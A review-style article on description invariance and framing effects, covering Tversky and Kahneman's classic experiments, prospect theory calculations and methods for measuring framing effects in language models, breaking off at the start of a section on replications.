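# Framing effects and violations of description invariance in humans and language models

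## What description invariance requires

Description invariance requires that a choice stay the same when the same problem is described in different words. Most theories of rational choice assume it, but people violate it in systematic ways. A framing effect is a change in choice caused only by how the outcomes are described. Psychologists have studied these effects since around 1980, and more recently researchers have run similar experiments on language models.

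In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986) asked 126 people, most likely students, to assume they were $300 richer and choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. They asked another 128 people to assume they were $500 richer and choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups therefore had the same choice between being $400 richer for certain and having an even chance of being $300 or $500 richer. In the first group, 72% took the sure option, compared with 36% in the second.

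To state the requirement exactly, let d and d′ be two descriptions, and let P(d) be the problem that d describes: the options, their possible outcomes and the probabilities. Each description has its own names for the options, so a matching m pairs every option in d with the option in d′ that has the same outcomes at the same probabilities. Let C(d) be what the chooser picks under d. Then:

if P(d) = P(d′), then C(d′) = m(C(d)).

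In the example, m pairs "gain $100 for sure" with "lose $100 for sure". If a chooser's answers vary from one occasion to another, the chance of picking option a under d must equal the chance of picking m(a) under d′. Either way, the condition requires only that choices match across descriptions, so someone who picks a terrible option under both descriptions satisfies it.

Description invariance is difficult to define because it depends on what counts as the "same" problem. On a strict reading, two descriptions give the same problem whenever one can be derived from the other by logic and arithmetic, whether or not the chooser can follow the steps. Tversky and Kahneman set a weaker standard. They require the same choice under two characterizations that the decision maker, "upon reflection, would view as alternative descriptions of the ...", even if the decision maker has not stopped to reflect.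 The slightly earlier *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) applies the requirement to descriptions that people recognize as equivalent when they see them together.

A choice can violate description invariance on one reading but not the other. A ticket that pays $100 if 2^61 − 1 is prime is logically equivalent to one that pays $100 outright, because that number is prime. Someone who offers less for the prime-number ticket violates the strict requirement, but it would be odd to call this a framing effect, and on the reflective reading it isn't one unless "reflection" includes a long calculation. The reflective reading also depends partly on the chooser's own judgment. On that reading, a person who thinks it over and still insists that losing $100 out of $500 differs from gaining $100 on top of $300 can answer differently in the two cases without violating invariance.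 Experimenters therefore look for pairs of descriptions that are strictly equivalent and easy to recognize as equivalent.

### Its place in decision theory

The standard theory of rational choice under risk is expected utility theory. It assigns each outcome a number for how much the chooser wants it (its utility), multiplies that by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and recommends the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule from simpler principles in the 1940s. Tversky and Kahneman found four substantive principles underneath it and ranked them, from the one theorists had disputed most to the one nobody disputed:

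- Cancellation: ignore any state of the world in which all the options have the same outcome.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Dominance: if one option is better in some state and at least as good in every other, choose it.
- Invariance: different descriptions of one problem lead to the same choice.

In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais, and later Daniel Ellsberg, produced examples in which sensible people violate cancellation. Transitivity also looks doubtful if one allows for regret, since how much a person regrets an outcome depends on what the alternative would have brought. In both cases theorists could drop or loosen the principle and keep the rest as a theory of rational choice that also fits what people do. Tversky and Kahneman argued that this is not possible for dominance and invariance, because a theory of rational choice needs both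 principles and people violate them. They concluded that no single theory can be both the standard for choice and a description of it. Experiments support the claim that people violate these principles, but the claim that invariance is indispensable rests mostly on the intuition that a change of form should not affect the choice if the actual outcomes stay the same.

Description invariance is at the top of the ranking but is usually missing from the list of axioms, because the axioms of expected utility theory apply to lotteries or acts rather than to sentences. A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. "A sure gain of $100 after receiving $300" and "a sure loss of $100 after receiving $500" both become the lottery that yields $400 with probability 1. A preference relation can place that lottery above or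 below the coin toss, but not both, so a violation of invariance cannot be expressed within the theory. Invariance matters earlier, when somebody turns the words into lotteries or acts. That step requires decisions about which states and outcomes to tell apart (the statistician Leonard Savage's problem of "small worlds"), and the axioms do not supply those decisions.

The principle is also called "extensionality", a term the economist Kenneth Arrow borrowed from logicians. Arrow (1981) used it in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, a presidential address he gave in June 1981 that a journal published the next year. It means that a choice depends on the set of available options and not on how anyone describes that set. In Arrow's example, a shopper with income M who faces prices p can afford every bundle of goods x for which p·x ≤ M. If all prices and the income double, the condition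 becomes 2p·x ≤ 2M, which picks out the same bundles, so economists conclude without hesitation that the shopper will buy the same things. Arrow pointed out that this everyday step in economics already assumes extensionality, and that psychologists had evidence against it.

### Two ways to guarantee it

Kahneman and Tversky could think of only two ways to guarantee invariance: translate every problem into a standard form before judging it, or value outcomes and probabilities linearly.

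The chooser needs to translate each description d into a standard form, or canonical representation, K(d), such that K(d) = K(d′) whenever d and d′ describe the same problem, and then choose based on K(d) alone. For money, K could be total wealth, which is why business students were told to think in total assets and ignore gains and losses. An expected utility maximizer whose utility depends on total wealth is invariant for this reason, whatever their attitude to risk.

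People do this kind of translation effortlessly in other areas. A white disc still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light. Tversky and Kahneman note that listeners quickly recode what they hear into a form that no longer distinguishes an active sentence from a passive one. People do not seem to translate choices automatically, and doing it deliberately is hard because they would have to combine the outcomes of every decision they face at the same time, which soon becomes too much to do in one's head. The standard form is also unclear when the outcomes are something other than money. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether people should judge a public health policy by overall mortality, by deaths from disease, or by deaths from the one disease under study. Invariance does not settle this, because a hospital that restates everything as survival and one that restates everything as mortality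 are both consistent, yet they might choose different treatments.

Linear valuation needs no translation at all. Suppose the chooser measures outcomes from a reference point r, the level from which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss, and values an option with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … at

Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − r) = Σ pᵢxᵢ − r.

The equality holds because the probabilities add up to 1. Moving the reference point therefore changes every option's value by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. Measured from $300, the sure option and the coin toss in the opening example are both worth 100; measured from $500, both are worth −100. A linear chooser is indifferent either way, but can't be risk-averse or risk-seeking. Kahneman and Tversky saw some appeal in risk neutrality where lives are at stake, but called it clearly inadequate for financial choices. It also makes no sense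 for outcomes with no natural unit.

Prospect theory, which the two psychologists published in 1979, describes choosers who do neither of these things. It has a framing phase and an evaluation phase. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, define a decision frame as the decision maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies that belong to a choice. The wording of the problem shapes the frame, and so do the person's norms, habits and character. (Researchers often use "frame" for the wording itself. Strictly, an experimenter controls only the wording and hopes that the frame follows.)

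In the evaluation phase, take a prospect that yields x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise leaves things as they are. Its value is

V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y).

Here the value function v applies to gains and losses from the reference point, not to total wealth, and v(0) = 0. It gets flatter farther from zero in both directions, so the step from $100 to $200 feels bigger than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. The function π turns probabilities into decision weights. It overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones, with π(0) = 0 and π(1) = 1. The equation needs a small change when every outcome is a gain or every outcome is a loss.

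Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on these curves, in a revised version of the theory that coincides with the formula above for a gamble between one amount and nothing, except that gains and losses have separate weights. They used

v(x) = x^α for gains, v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses, and π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Their 25 graduate students had median values of 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 for γ with gains and 0.69 with losses. With these values, in the opening example, the sure $100 is worth about 57.5 from the $300 reference point and the coin toss about 0.42 × 105.9 = 44.5, so the theory predicts the sure option. From the $500 reference point, the sure loss is worth about −129.5 and the coin toss about −108.2, so it predicts the coin toss. Both predictions match what most people chose in each group. Loss aversion contributes nothing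 to this switch, since 2.25 multiplies both options on the loss side. The switch comes from the curvature of v and the low weight on a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman had called the theory an approximate and simplified description in 1981, and medians from 25 people cannot explain why the shares were specifically 72% and 36%.

### Redescription and its neighbors

Many experiments compare gains with losses without testing description invariance. Kahneman and Tversky report that large majorities prefer $800 for sure to an 85% chance of $1,000, but prefer an 85% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $800. This reversal, when real gains become real losses of the same size, is called reflection. The two problems leave people with different amounts of money, so changing preference between them does not violate description invariance. Kahneman and Tversky make the same point when they presume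 that people are entitled to their own values. The opening example was a redescription because the extra $200 of starting money exactly offset the change from gains to losses. Without that money, it would show only reflection. In prospect theory, reflection and framing effects have a common source, which may be why people confuse them so easily.

Two scenarios that seem to differ only in wording can also describe different situations. In a telephone survey that Tversky and Kahneman describe, respondents judged a company's wage decision in a town with high unemployment. When there was no inflation and the company cut wages by 7%, 62% called the decision unfair. When inflation was 12% and the company raised wages by 5%, only 22% did. Purchasing power falls by 7% in the first case and 6.25% (1 − 1.05/1.12) in the second, and a town with 12% inflation differs from a town with none in many other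 ways. The result may well reveal a money illusion, the habit of judging wages by their nominal amount rather than by what they buy. But it is weaker evidence against invariance than different responses to two descriptions of the same town would be.

People's preferences can also change with how the experimenter asks for them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between two gambles and also name the certain payment they would find just as good as each gamble. Arrow reports that in many cases people put the lower price on the gamble they had chosen. The gambles and their descriptions stayed the same, and only the form of the answer changed. Arrow counted this reversal as a violation of transitivity.

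Two kinds of true redescription recur in the literature. Risky-choice framing sets a sure option against a gamble and states the outcomes of both as gains or as losses. The best-known case is Tversky and Kahneman's "Asian disease" problem, where the outcomes are lives saved or lives lost. Attribute framing describes one property of one thing in positive or negative terms. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, for example, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether somebody should go ahead with a treatment, an investment or a legal claim, and gave the odds as either an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. These questions don't set a sure option against a gamble, so the effect need not be a switch between caution and risk-taking.

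Arrow describes an experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues in which physicians chose between surgery and radiation for cancer. When the outcomes were given as survival rates, 84% chose surgery, compared with 50% when they were given as mortality rates. The wording changes a rate, as in attribute framing, but the physicians are still choosing between two risky options. Arrow points out that anyone can convert one set of figures into the other by subtracting from 1, so this pair comes close to satisfying both the strict and the reflective reading.

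### Measuring a framing effect

Most experiments on people are between-subject, meaning that one group reads the gain wording and another reads the loss wording. For risky choices, the natural measure is the framing gap, which is the percentage choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the percentage choosing it under loss wording. In the opening example, the gap is 72 − 36 = 36 percentage points.

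If the two groups represent the same population and each person has one settled answer to each question, a gap of 36 points means that between 36% and 92% of people answer inconsistently. At least 36% would move from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changes from gains to losses. At most 64% would, since only 64% took the gamble under loss wording. In that case another 28% would move the opposite way and 8% would answer consistently. A gap of zero can also hide inconsistency, because switches in opposite directions cancel. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1981, about a pair of gambles that differed only in the scale of the probabilities, that prospect theory predicts a shift in the group but does not predict a reversal by every individual.

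In a within-subject design, the same person sees both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 72 physicians to choose between a 20% chance of a normal life with 30 years to go and a 25% chance of one with 18 years to go. They also presented the choice in two steps, with a 25% chance that the tumor is treatable and, if it is, a choice between a treatment that gives an 80% chance of the 30 years and one that gives the 18 years for certain. The overall odds are the same in both versions, because 80% of 25% is 20%. Of the physicians who chose the chance of 30 years under the plain wording, 56% chose the 18 years under the two-step wording. A between-subject study cannot show which people reverse their choices. However, a person who sees both versions may notice the connection and answer consistently because of it, so a within-subject design could understate how much wording affects people who see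 only one version.

People also give inconsistent answers when the wording doesn't change. In the 1992 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in different sessions, days apart, and the cash values people gave the same gamble from one session to the next had an average correlation of only .55. Some of the switching in any within-subject study is therefore random noise.

The same problem is unavoidable with language models. A model answers a piece of text, the prompt, by drawing one word fragment after another from a probability distribution. Because of this process, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) ran each prompt ten times on each of 20 models at temperature 1 and analysed the proportions of each answer. They also sort models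 into two groups that recur throughout this literature: conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

To show a framing effect, a model's answers must differ across wordings more often than they differ when the identical prompt is repeated, a rate called the same-frame baseline. Suppose a model picks the sure option with probability a under gain wording and b under loss wording. One answer from each wording will disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two answers to the same wording will disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) for gain wording and 2b(1 − b) for loss wording. Subtracting the average of those two baselines from the disagreement across wordings leaves (a − b)², the square of the framing gap written as a proportion. A model that chooses at random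 between two options, with equal probability under both wordings, gives different answers across wordings in half of all comparisons but has no framing effect. Because the gap is squared, a framing gap of 36 percentage points adds only about 13 points of disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 32 scenarios, three times per prompt. Answers disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons between responses to the same wording and 34.32% of comparisons between responses to opposite wordings, so random variation accounts for only a small part of the disagreement they found. Because the models could answer yes, no or uncertain, they also distinguished a category change, which is any difference between two answers, from a direct reversal between yes and no. Counting only reversals would miss a model that recommends a treatment under one wording and answers "uncertain" under the other.

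Other scores do not necessarily test description invariance. Ge and colleagues define "frame consistency" as 1 minus the average distance between p(gain) and 1 − p(loss), where p is how often a model picks a given prospect. A model that always picks the prospect in the gain version and never in the loss version gets the top score. This makes sense under reflection, where the better of two gains becomes the worse of two losses. But if the two versions described the same outcomes, those choices would be the largest possible violation of invariance.

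A small framing gap can also be an artifact of the problem. In one condition of *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings, so the gap was close to zero. These choices satisfy invariance, but a problem on which the model almost never chooses the gamble has little power to detect an effect of wording. The study also used one fixed scenario for each type of content, so any effect within a content type could reflect either a general sensitivity to wording or a quirk of that scenario.

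## Tversky and Kahneman's experiments

Research on framing effects grew out of a set of short questionnaires, most of which Tversky and Kahneman gave to students in classrooms at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. They published the answers in their 1981 paper and, with several new problems, in their 1986 paper. Most comparisons were between-subject.

### The Asian disease problem

In the best-known problem, 152 students read that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual Asian disease that was expected to kill 600 people. They chose between two programs. The first would save 200 people. The second had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose the first program.

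Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would. 22% chose the first program, so the framing gap was 50 percentage points.

If 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die, so Tversky and Kahneman treated the two versions as the same problem. Critics later asked whether readers take "200 people will be saved" to specify what happens to the other 400. On average 400 people die under either program, so a reasonable person could choose either one. If each student had one settled answer to each version, between 50% and 94% of them would have answered the two versions inconsistently. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians, but did not report the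 figures.

Prospect theory explains the shift by a change of reference point. The "saved" wording suggests a comparison with what happens if nobody acts and all 600 die, so each survivor counts as a gain. The "die" wording suggests a comparison with a world in which nobody dies, so each death counts as a loss. The formulas and median estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 show how this could reverse the choice. Dividing everything by the value of 600 lives gets rid of the units. For gains:

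- sure program: v(200)/v(600) = (1/3)^0.88 ≈ 0.38
- gamble: π(1/3) = (1/3)^0.61 / [(1/3)^0.61 + (2/3)^0.61]^(1/0.61) ≈ 0.34

For losses, with 0.69 in place of 0.61 in the weighting function:

- sure program: (400/600)^0.88 ≈ 0.70
- gamble: π(2/3) ≈ 0.56

The sure program therefore has a higher value than the gamble when the outcomes are gains, and a lower value when they are losses. Loss aversion again does not change which option ranks higher.

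Different parts of the theory explain the two preferences. With gains, the weight on a 1/3 probability is almost exactly 1/3, so nearly all of the sure program's advantage comes from the curvature of the value function. With losses, curvature makes only a small difference (0.70 against 0.67), and most of the gamble's advantage comes from the low weight on a 2/3 probability.

The estimates come from money gambles, and people may value lives differently from money, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. They also imply a much wider margin with losses than with gains, but the actual majorities were similar, at 78% with losses and 72% with gains.

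### Gains and losses of money

The endowment pair from the previous section, in which people were $300 or $500 richer before they chose, shows the same kind of shift with money. Tversky and Kahneman ruled out the possibility that people took more risks because they had an extra $200, since a $200 difference in initial wealth had little or no effect on choices in additional questions. They also ruled out regret, because the final amounts, and so the possible regrets, are identical in the two versions.

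The next problem put a gain and a loss in front of the same person. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to look at two decisions together before answering either of them:

- Decision 1: a sure gain of $240 (84% chose this) or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (16%).
- Decision 2: a sure loss of $750 (13%) or a 75% chance of losing $1,000 (87%).

Most students chose the sure gain of $240 in decision 1, and most chose the gamble over the sure loss in decision 2; 73% did both. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, the gamble in decision 1 and the sure loss of $750 in decision 2, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That pair is $10 better in either outcome, but only 3% of the students chose it. When another 86 students saw just the two combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

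The $10 comes from the first decision, where the gamble is worth $250 on average and the sure option $240. In the second decision, both options are worth −$750 on average. Most people therefore gave up $10 on average to avoid a risk in the first decision, then accepted a risk of the same size in the second without being compensated for it.

With the 1992 median estimates, prospect theory predicts only one of the two majority choices. It predicts the gamble in decision 2 by a wide margin. In decision 1 it also values the gamble very slightly more than the sure gain, at 0.291 against 0.285 in units of the value of $1,000, although 84% of the students took the sure gain. The 1981 explanation relied only on the general shape of the curves, which can produce both majorities, but these estimates don't.

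The comparison is also a little loose as a test of description invariance. The two separate decisions allow four combinations, but the combined question offered only two of them. To count the result as a violation of invariance, one has to assume that removing options a person didn't want wouldn't change their choice. The violation of dominance doesn't require this assumption, because everyone who chose the worse pair could have chosen the better one.

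### Marble lotteries

A pair of lotteries from the 1986 paper shows how a change of format can hide dominance. A marble comes out of a box at random, and its color determines what the player wins or loses. Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 people a choice between A and B, and 124 people a choice between C and D:

| Lottery | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
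| B | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |
| C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | none | 3%: lose $15 |
| D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | none | 2%: lose $15 |

Lottery B pays at least as much as lottery A for every color, and more for green and blue. All 88 people chose B. Lottery C is A with the two $15 losses merged into one color, and D is B with the two $45 prizes merged. Merging the colors doesn't change the chance of winning or losing any amount, but 58% of people chose C over D, even though C is the worse lottery. In answer to a separate question, most people also put a higher cash value on C than on D.

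Merging the colors makes the comparison misleading. Green now wins $30 in C and loses $10 in D, and C has two winning colors and one losing color while D has one and two. Prospect theory in its original form adds a second reason. It gives each probability its own weight, and small probabilities weigh more when they are split up:

π(0.01) + π(0.06) > π(0.07).

With the 1992 curve for gains, the two sides are about 0.20 and 0.16, although that curve fits well only between 5% and 95%. C splits its winning chances between two prizes, so together they get more weight than the single 7% chance in D.

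The economist Mark Machina had called prospect theory unacceptable as a description of behavior because it implies violations of dominance. Tversky and Kahneman replied that people do violate dominance, as the marble lotteries show. But their 1992 version of the theory weights cumulative probabilities (the chance of an outcome at least this good or at least this bad) and always satisfies dominance. They acknowledged that it can no longer explain why people pick a dominated lottery when the format hides the dominance.

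Choosing between A and B is the same problem as choosing between C and D if an option is a list of amounts and probabilities, but not if it is an assignment of payoffs to colors, since a green marble wins $45 in B and loses $10 in D. A person who chooses C could point out that the colors are different, but it is hard to see why anyone would care about a marble's color apart from the money.

### Pseudo-certainty

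Another set of problems changes the way chance enters the description and leaves the prizes alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked:

- 77 people to choose between $30 for sure (78%) and an 80% chance of $45 (22%);
- 81 people to choose between a 25% chance of $30 (42%) and a 20% chance of $45 (58%);
- 85 people to choose in a two-stage game. There was a 75% chance that the game would end at once with nothing, and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. In the second stage they would get either $30 for sure (74%) or an 80% chance of $45 (26%), and they had to pick before the game began.

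Both winning probabilities in the second question are a quarter of those in the first. The majority chose the smaller prize in the first question and the larger one in the second, which violates expected utility theory. Maurice Allais had already discovered this pattern, which Tversky and Kahneman called the certainty effect. It doesn't violate description invariance, because a sure $30 and a 25% chance of $30 are different options.

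The two-stage game does test invariance. Choosing the "sure" $30 gives a 25% chance of $30, and choosing the gamble gives a 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% chance of $45. These are the same odds as in the second question, but people answered as they had answered the first. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people ignore the first stage because their choice doesn't matter if the game ends there. The $30 then looks certain, although the chance of getting it is only 25%. They called this the pseudo-certainty effect.

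In terms of prospect theory, someone will prefer the sure $30 in the first question and the 20% chance of $45 in the second if

π(0.20)/π(0.25) > v(30)/v(45) > π(0.80)/π(1).

With the 1992 medians, the three ratios are about 0.90, 0.70 and 0.61, so the condition holds. In the two-stage game, the theory predicts the first answer if the person ignores the first stage and the second if they multiply the probabilities. The equation doesn't determine which they will do.

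Tversky and Kahneman gave conflicting accounts of who answered the three problems. In 1981 they wrote that each problem went to a different group, but in 1986 they wrote that the same respondents answered all three in order. The group sizes of 77, 81 and 85 fit the 1981 account better. The discrepancy matters less because they also gave all three problems to another 205 people, in varying orders and without payment, and printed every combination of answers in a note.

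In the two-stage game, 112 of the 205 people chose the $30, but only 50 did when the same odds were stated plainly. That is a difference of 30 percentage points, but 104 people, or 51%, switched between these two equivalent problems: 83 chose the $30 only in the two-stage game, and 21 chose it only when the odds were stated plainly. Some of the switches could be noise, since nobody answered the same question twice, but noise alone would not produce such an imbalance. Between the first question and the two-stage game, 76% of the people kept the same answer, even though those problems have different odds.

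Regret could again be an alternative explanation. A player who gambles in the second stage and loses knows that the other choice would have paid $30, while a player who loses the plain 20% gamble may never find out what the other choice would have paid. Tversky and Kahneman therefore ran versions with numbered tickets, so that players would always know what the other option would have paid. Both effects were just as strong.

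The tumor problem described in the previous section shows the same effect in a medical decision. Among the 72 physicians who answered it, the share who preferred the treatment offering 18 years of life rose from 32% under the plain wording to 68% under the two-step wording. A group of 180 college students showed essentially the same pattern.

With losses the effect goes the other way, since a loss that looks certain is especially unattractive. Tversky and Kahneman report that most people would rather take a 10% chance of losing 75 lives than an 8% chance of losing 100. They then described the same odds in two steps. The disease had a 10% chance of being due to a dangerous virus, and if it was, one program would lose 75 lives for certain and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. With this description, people preferred the second program. Tversky and Kahneman also cite an unpublished study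 by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein of a vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine better when it was described as fully protecting against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases.

### Survival and mortality rates

The lung cancer study that Arrow discussed is the simplest rewording in this group. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), with Tversky as a fourth author, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. In one format they read how many out of 100 patients were alive, or how many had died, at three points in time:

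| | After treatment | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, alive | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation, alive | 100 | 77 | 22 |
| Surgery, dead | 10 | 32 | 66 |
| Radiation, dead | 0 | 23 | 78 |

In this format, 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians or business students who knew statistics than for patients. The difference among physicians, calculated from the figures in Arrow's address, was 34 percentage points, compared with 26 for all participants.

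Tversky and Kahneman explain the result by the risk of dying during treatment. Radiation cuts that risk from 10% to 0%, which seems like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. The value function predicts this because it is steepest near zero. If its exponent of 0.88 applied to numbers of patients, the difference between 0 and 10 deaths would be worth 7.6 units and the difference between 90 and 100 survivors 5.1, before accounting for loss aversion. The mortality wording would also shrink surgery's advantage after five years, from about 7.1 units when described as 34 survivors instead of 22 to 6.3 when described as 66 deaths instead of 78.

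McNeil and colleagues also varied whether the treatments were named and whether people saw life expectancies or cumulative probabilities. In all three groups, surgery was more attractive when the treatments were named and when people saw life expectancies. Both changes alter the information people receive, so they don't test description invariance.

### A tax example without risk

Framing effects can occur without a gamble. Tversky and Kahneman retell an example from a 1981 account by the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked his students about taxes on families with and without children. A tax table can start from the childless family and give parents an exemption, or start from a family with two children and charge the childless a premium.

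Suppose that at income y a childless family pays T₀(y) in tax and a family with two children pays T₂(y). The exemption for having children and the premium for being childless are then the same number, T₀(y) − T₂(y). Schelling's students didn't want rich parents to get a larger exemption than poor parents, but they did want the childless rich to pay a larger premium than the childless poor. No tax table can satisfy both preferences, because the first requires that the difference not grow with income and the second requires that it grow.

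This example involves no probabilities, so the weighting function cannot explain it. The starting point determines whether the difference looks like a favor to one family or a charge on the other. This was a classroom exercise, and Tversky and Kahneman give no percentages or number of students. It therefore shows how such a conflict can arise, but not how common it is.

Framing can also affect how people respond to prices. Tversky and Kahneman cited the economist Richard Thaler's example of credit-card companies, which wanted shops to call the difference between the cash price and the card price a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. If losses count for more than gains, customers will find it easier to give up a discount than to pay a surcharge of the same amount.

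### Real payoffs

Some of these problems involved real money. In the two-stage game, its two companion problems, and the choice between C and D, one participant in ten, chosen at random, played for real. Tversky and Kahneman also ran the two simultaneous decisions with real payoffs, after dividing the amounts by 50 and adding a third decision with only gains so that participants would make money overall. Of the 126 participants, 60% chose the dominated pair and 6% chose the better one. The endowment pair, the medical problems, and the disease problem were hypothetical.

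The real stakes were small. After the division by 50, choosing the dominated pair cost 20 cents, and only for the one participant in ten who played. D is worth only about 20 cents more than C on average. A modest incentive didn't make the errors disappear, but these results don't show what people would do if an error cost them a month's pay. The two-stage game had higher stakes, with prizes of $30 and $45. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the payments for the group of 205, people became less averse to risk, but the pattern hardly changed.

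Tversky and Kahneman thought that larger payments would not necessarily reduce framing effects, because payments work by making people concentrate and think for longer. That helps with careless mistakes, but someone who has misperceived the problem can think for a long time without noticing. Economists also argued that experience and markets would correct such errors. Tversky and Kahneman replied that people learn only from quick and accurate feedback, which managers and politicians often lack. They pointed to racetracks, where bettors have money at stake and plenty of practice but still underestimate how often a favorite comes second or third.

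### The comparison with visual illusions

Tversky and Kahneman first compared frames to viewpoints in the mountains. One peak can look taller than another from one place and shorter from somewhere else. A traveler who notices this knows that at least one impression is wrong, even without knowing the real heights. Similarly, a person who prefers one program when outcomes are described as people "saved" and the other when they are described as people who "die" can tell that something needs to change without knowing what.

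In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman compared the marbles problem to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two lines make the shorter line look longer. Drawing a rectangle around the figure makes the true lengths clear, much as listing the marbles by color makes it clear that B is better than A. People can then infer which line is longer because they see that one extends past the other.

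Tversky and Kahneman also showed both versions of the disease problem to the same people and discussed the conflict with them. Many still wanted the sure program in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version, but also wanted their answers to be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that framing effects are more like illusions than errors of calculation, which usually lose their appeal once someone points them out. They don't report how many people reacted this way.

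The analogy is weaker for correcting the error. A ruler can show which line is longer, but Tversky and Kahneman point out that there is no objective standard for how attractive an option is. With the two simultaneous decisions, adding up the payoffs shows which choice to give up. But in the disease problem and the two-stage game, a person can see that their answers conflict and still not know which one to change.

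### The argument that one theory cannot do both jobs

From these results Tversky and Kahneman argued that no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate (right about how people should choose) and descriptively accurate (right about how they do choose). Their argument has three steps:

1. A normatively adequate theory must rule out violations of invariance.
2. People violate invariance often and in predictable directions, so a descriptively accurate theory must allow violations.
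3. No theory can both rule them out and allow them.

Step 2 depends on the violations being predictable. If people's answers varied only at random, a theorist could keep invariance and treat the variation as noise.

Tversky and Kahneman used the two-stage game to show why weakening the cancellation principle, as theorists had done after Allais, isn't enough to explain people's choices. People follow cancellation in this game by ignoring the stage that is the same for both options, but they violate it when they see the same odds in one step. A theory that depends only on the final amounts and probabilities must predict the same choice in both cases, however much it weakens cancellation. Tversky and Kahneman found that, of the theories they reviewed, only prospect theory could accommodate the violations of dominance and invariance, but they did not claim that people ought to follow it.

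The argument also requires that the paired problems be the same. Invariance applies to two descriptions d and d′ only if P(d) = P(d′). If the students understood the disease programs differently under the two wordings, they could prefer the sure program under one and the gamble under the other without violating invariance. A single theory could then both require invariance and describe their choices.

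The premise is more secure for some pairs than for others. It takes one subtraction to turn survival rates into mortality rates, and one multiplication to turn the two-stage game into plain odds. The endowment pair also requires that only the final amount of money matters, and not how a person came to have it. The 1981 paper has two further pairs in which that assumption does nearly all the work:

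- Tversky and Kahneman asked 183 people to imagine arriving at a theater and finding that they had lost a $10 bill, and 88% would still pay $10 for a ticket. Another 200 imagined that they had lost a ticket they had already bought for $10, and only 46% would buy another.
- In the other pair, people were about to buy a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total and could save $5 on the calculator by driving 20 minutes to another store. When the calculator cost $15, 68% would make the trip. When it cost $125, 29% would.

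The money at stake is the same within each pair, but losing a ticket and losing a bill are different events, and a discount on a $15 calculator is a different offer from a discount on a $125 one. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the answers to mental accounting, in which people, for example, add the price of a second ticket to the cost of seeing the play, bringing it to $20. That may be right, but the pairs don't support step 2 because each presents two different situations, not two descriptions of the same one.

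Tversky and Kahneman accepted in 1981 that a frame can change how people experience an outcome. Someone who thinks in terms of total wealth may be less upset by an occasional loss, and a setback can hurt less when seen as the cost of some benefit than as a loss that brings no benefit. If such feelings are part of the outcome, two wordings that describe the same amount of money or number of deaths can lead to different outcomes, and a person might have a good reason to choose differently. They also wrote in 1981 that reversals of preference are not necessarily irrational, because looking for other ways to frame a problem takes effort. In 1986 they were harsher, writing that these violations of invariance and dominance "cannot be defended on normative grounds".

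## Replications, pooled results and field studies in people

Tversky and Kahneman's argument depends on people violating description invariance often and in a predictable direction. Most of their evidence came from classrooms, with roughly 100 to 200 people answering each problem. Other researchers have since repeated the disease problem with far larger samples and pooled the results of hundreds of related experiments. The effect replicates reliably at about half its original size, but is much harder to find when researchers change the wording of a pay contract in a real workplace.

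### The disease problem with larger samples

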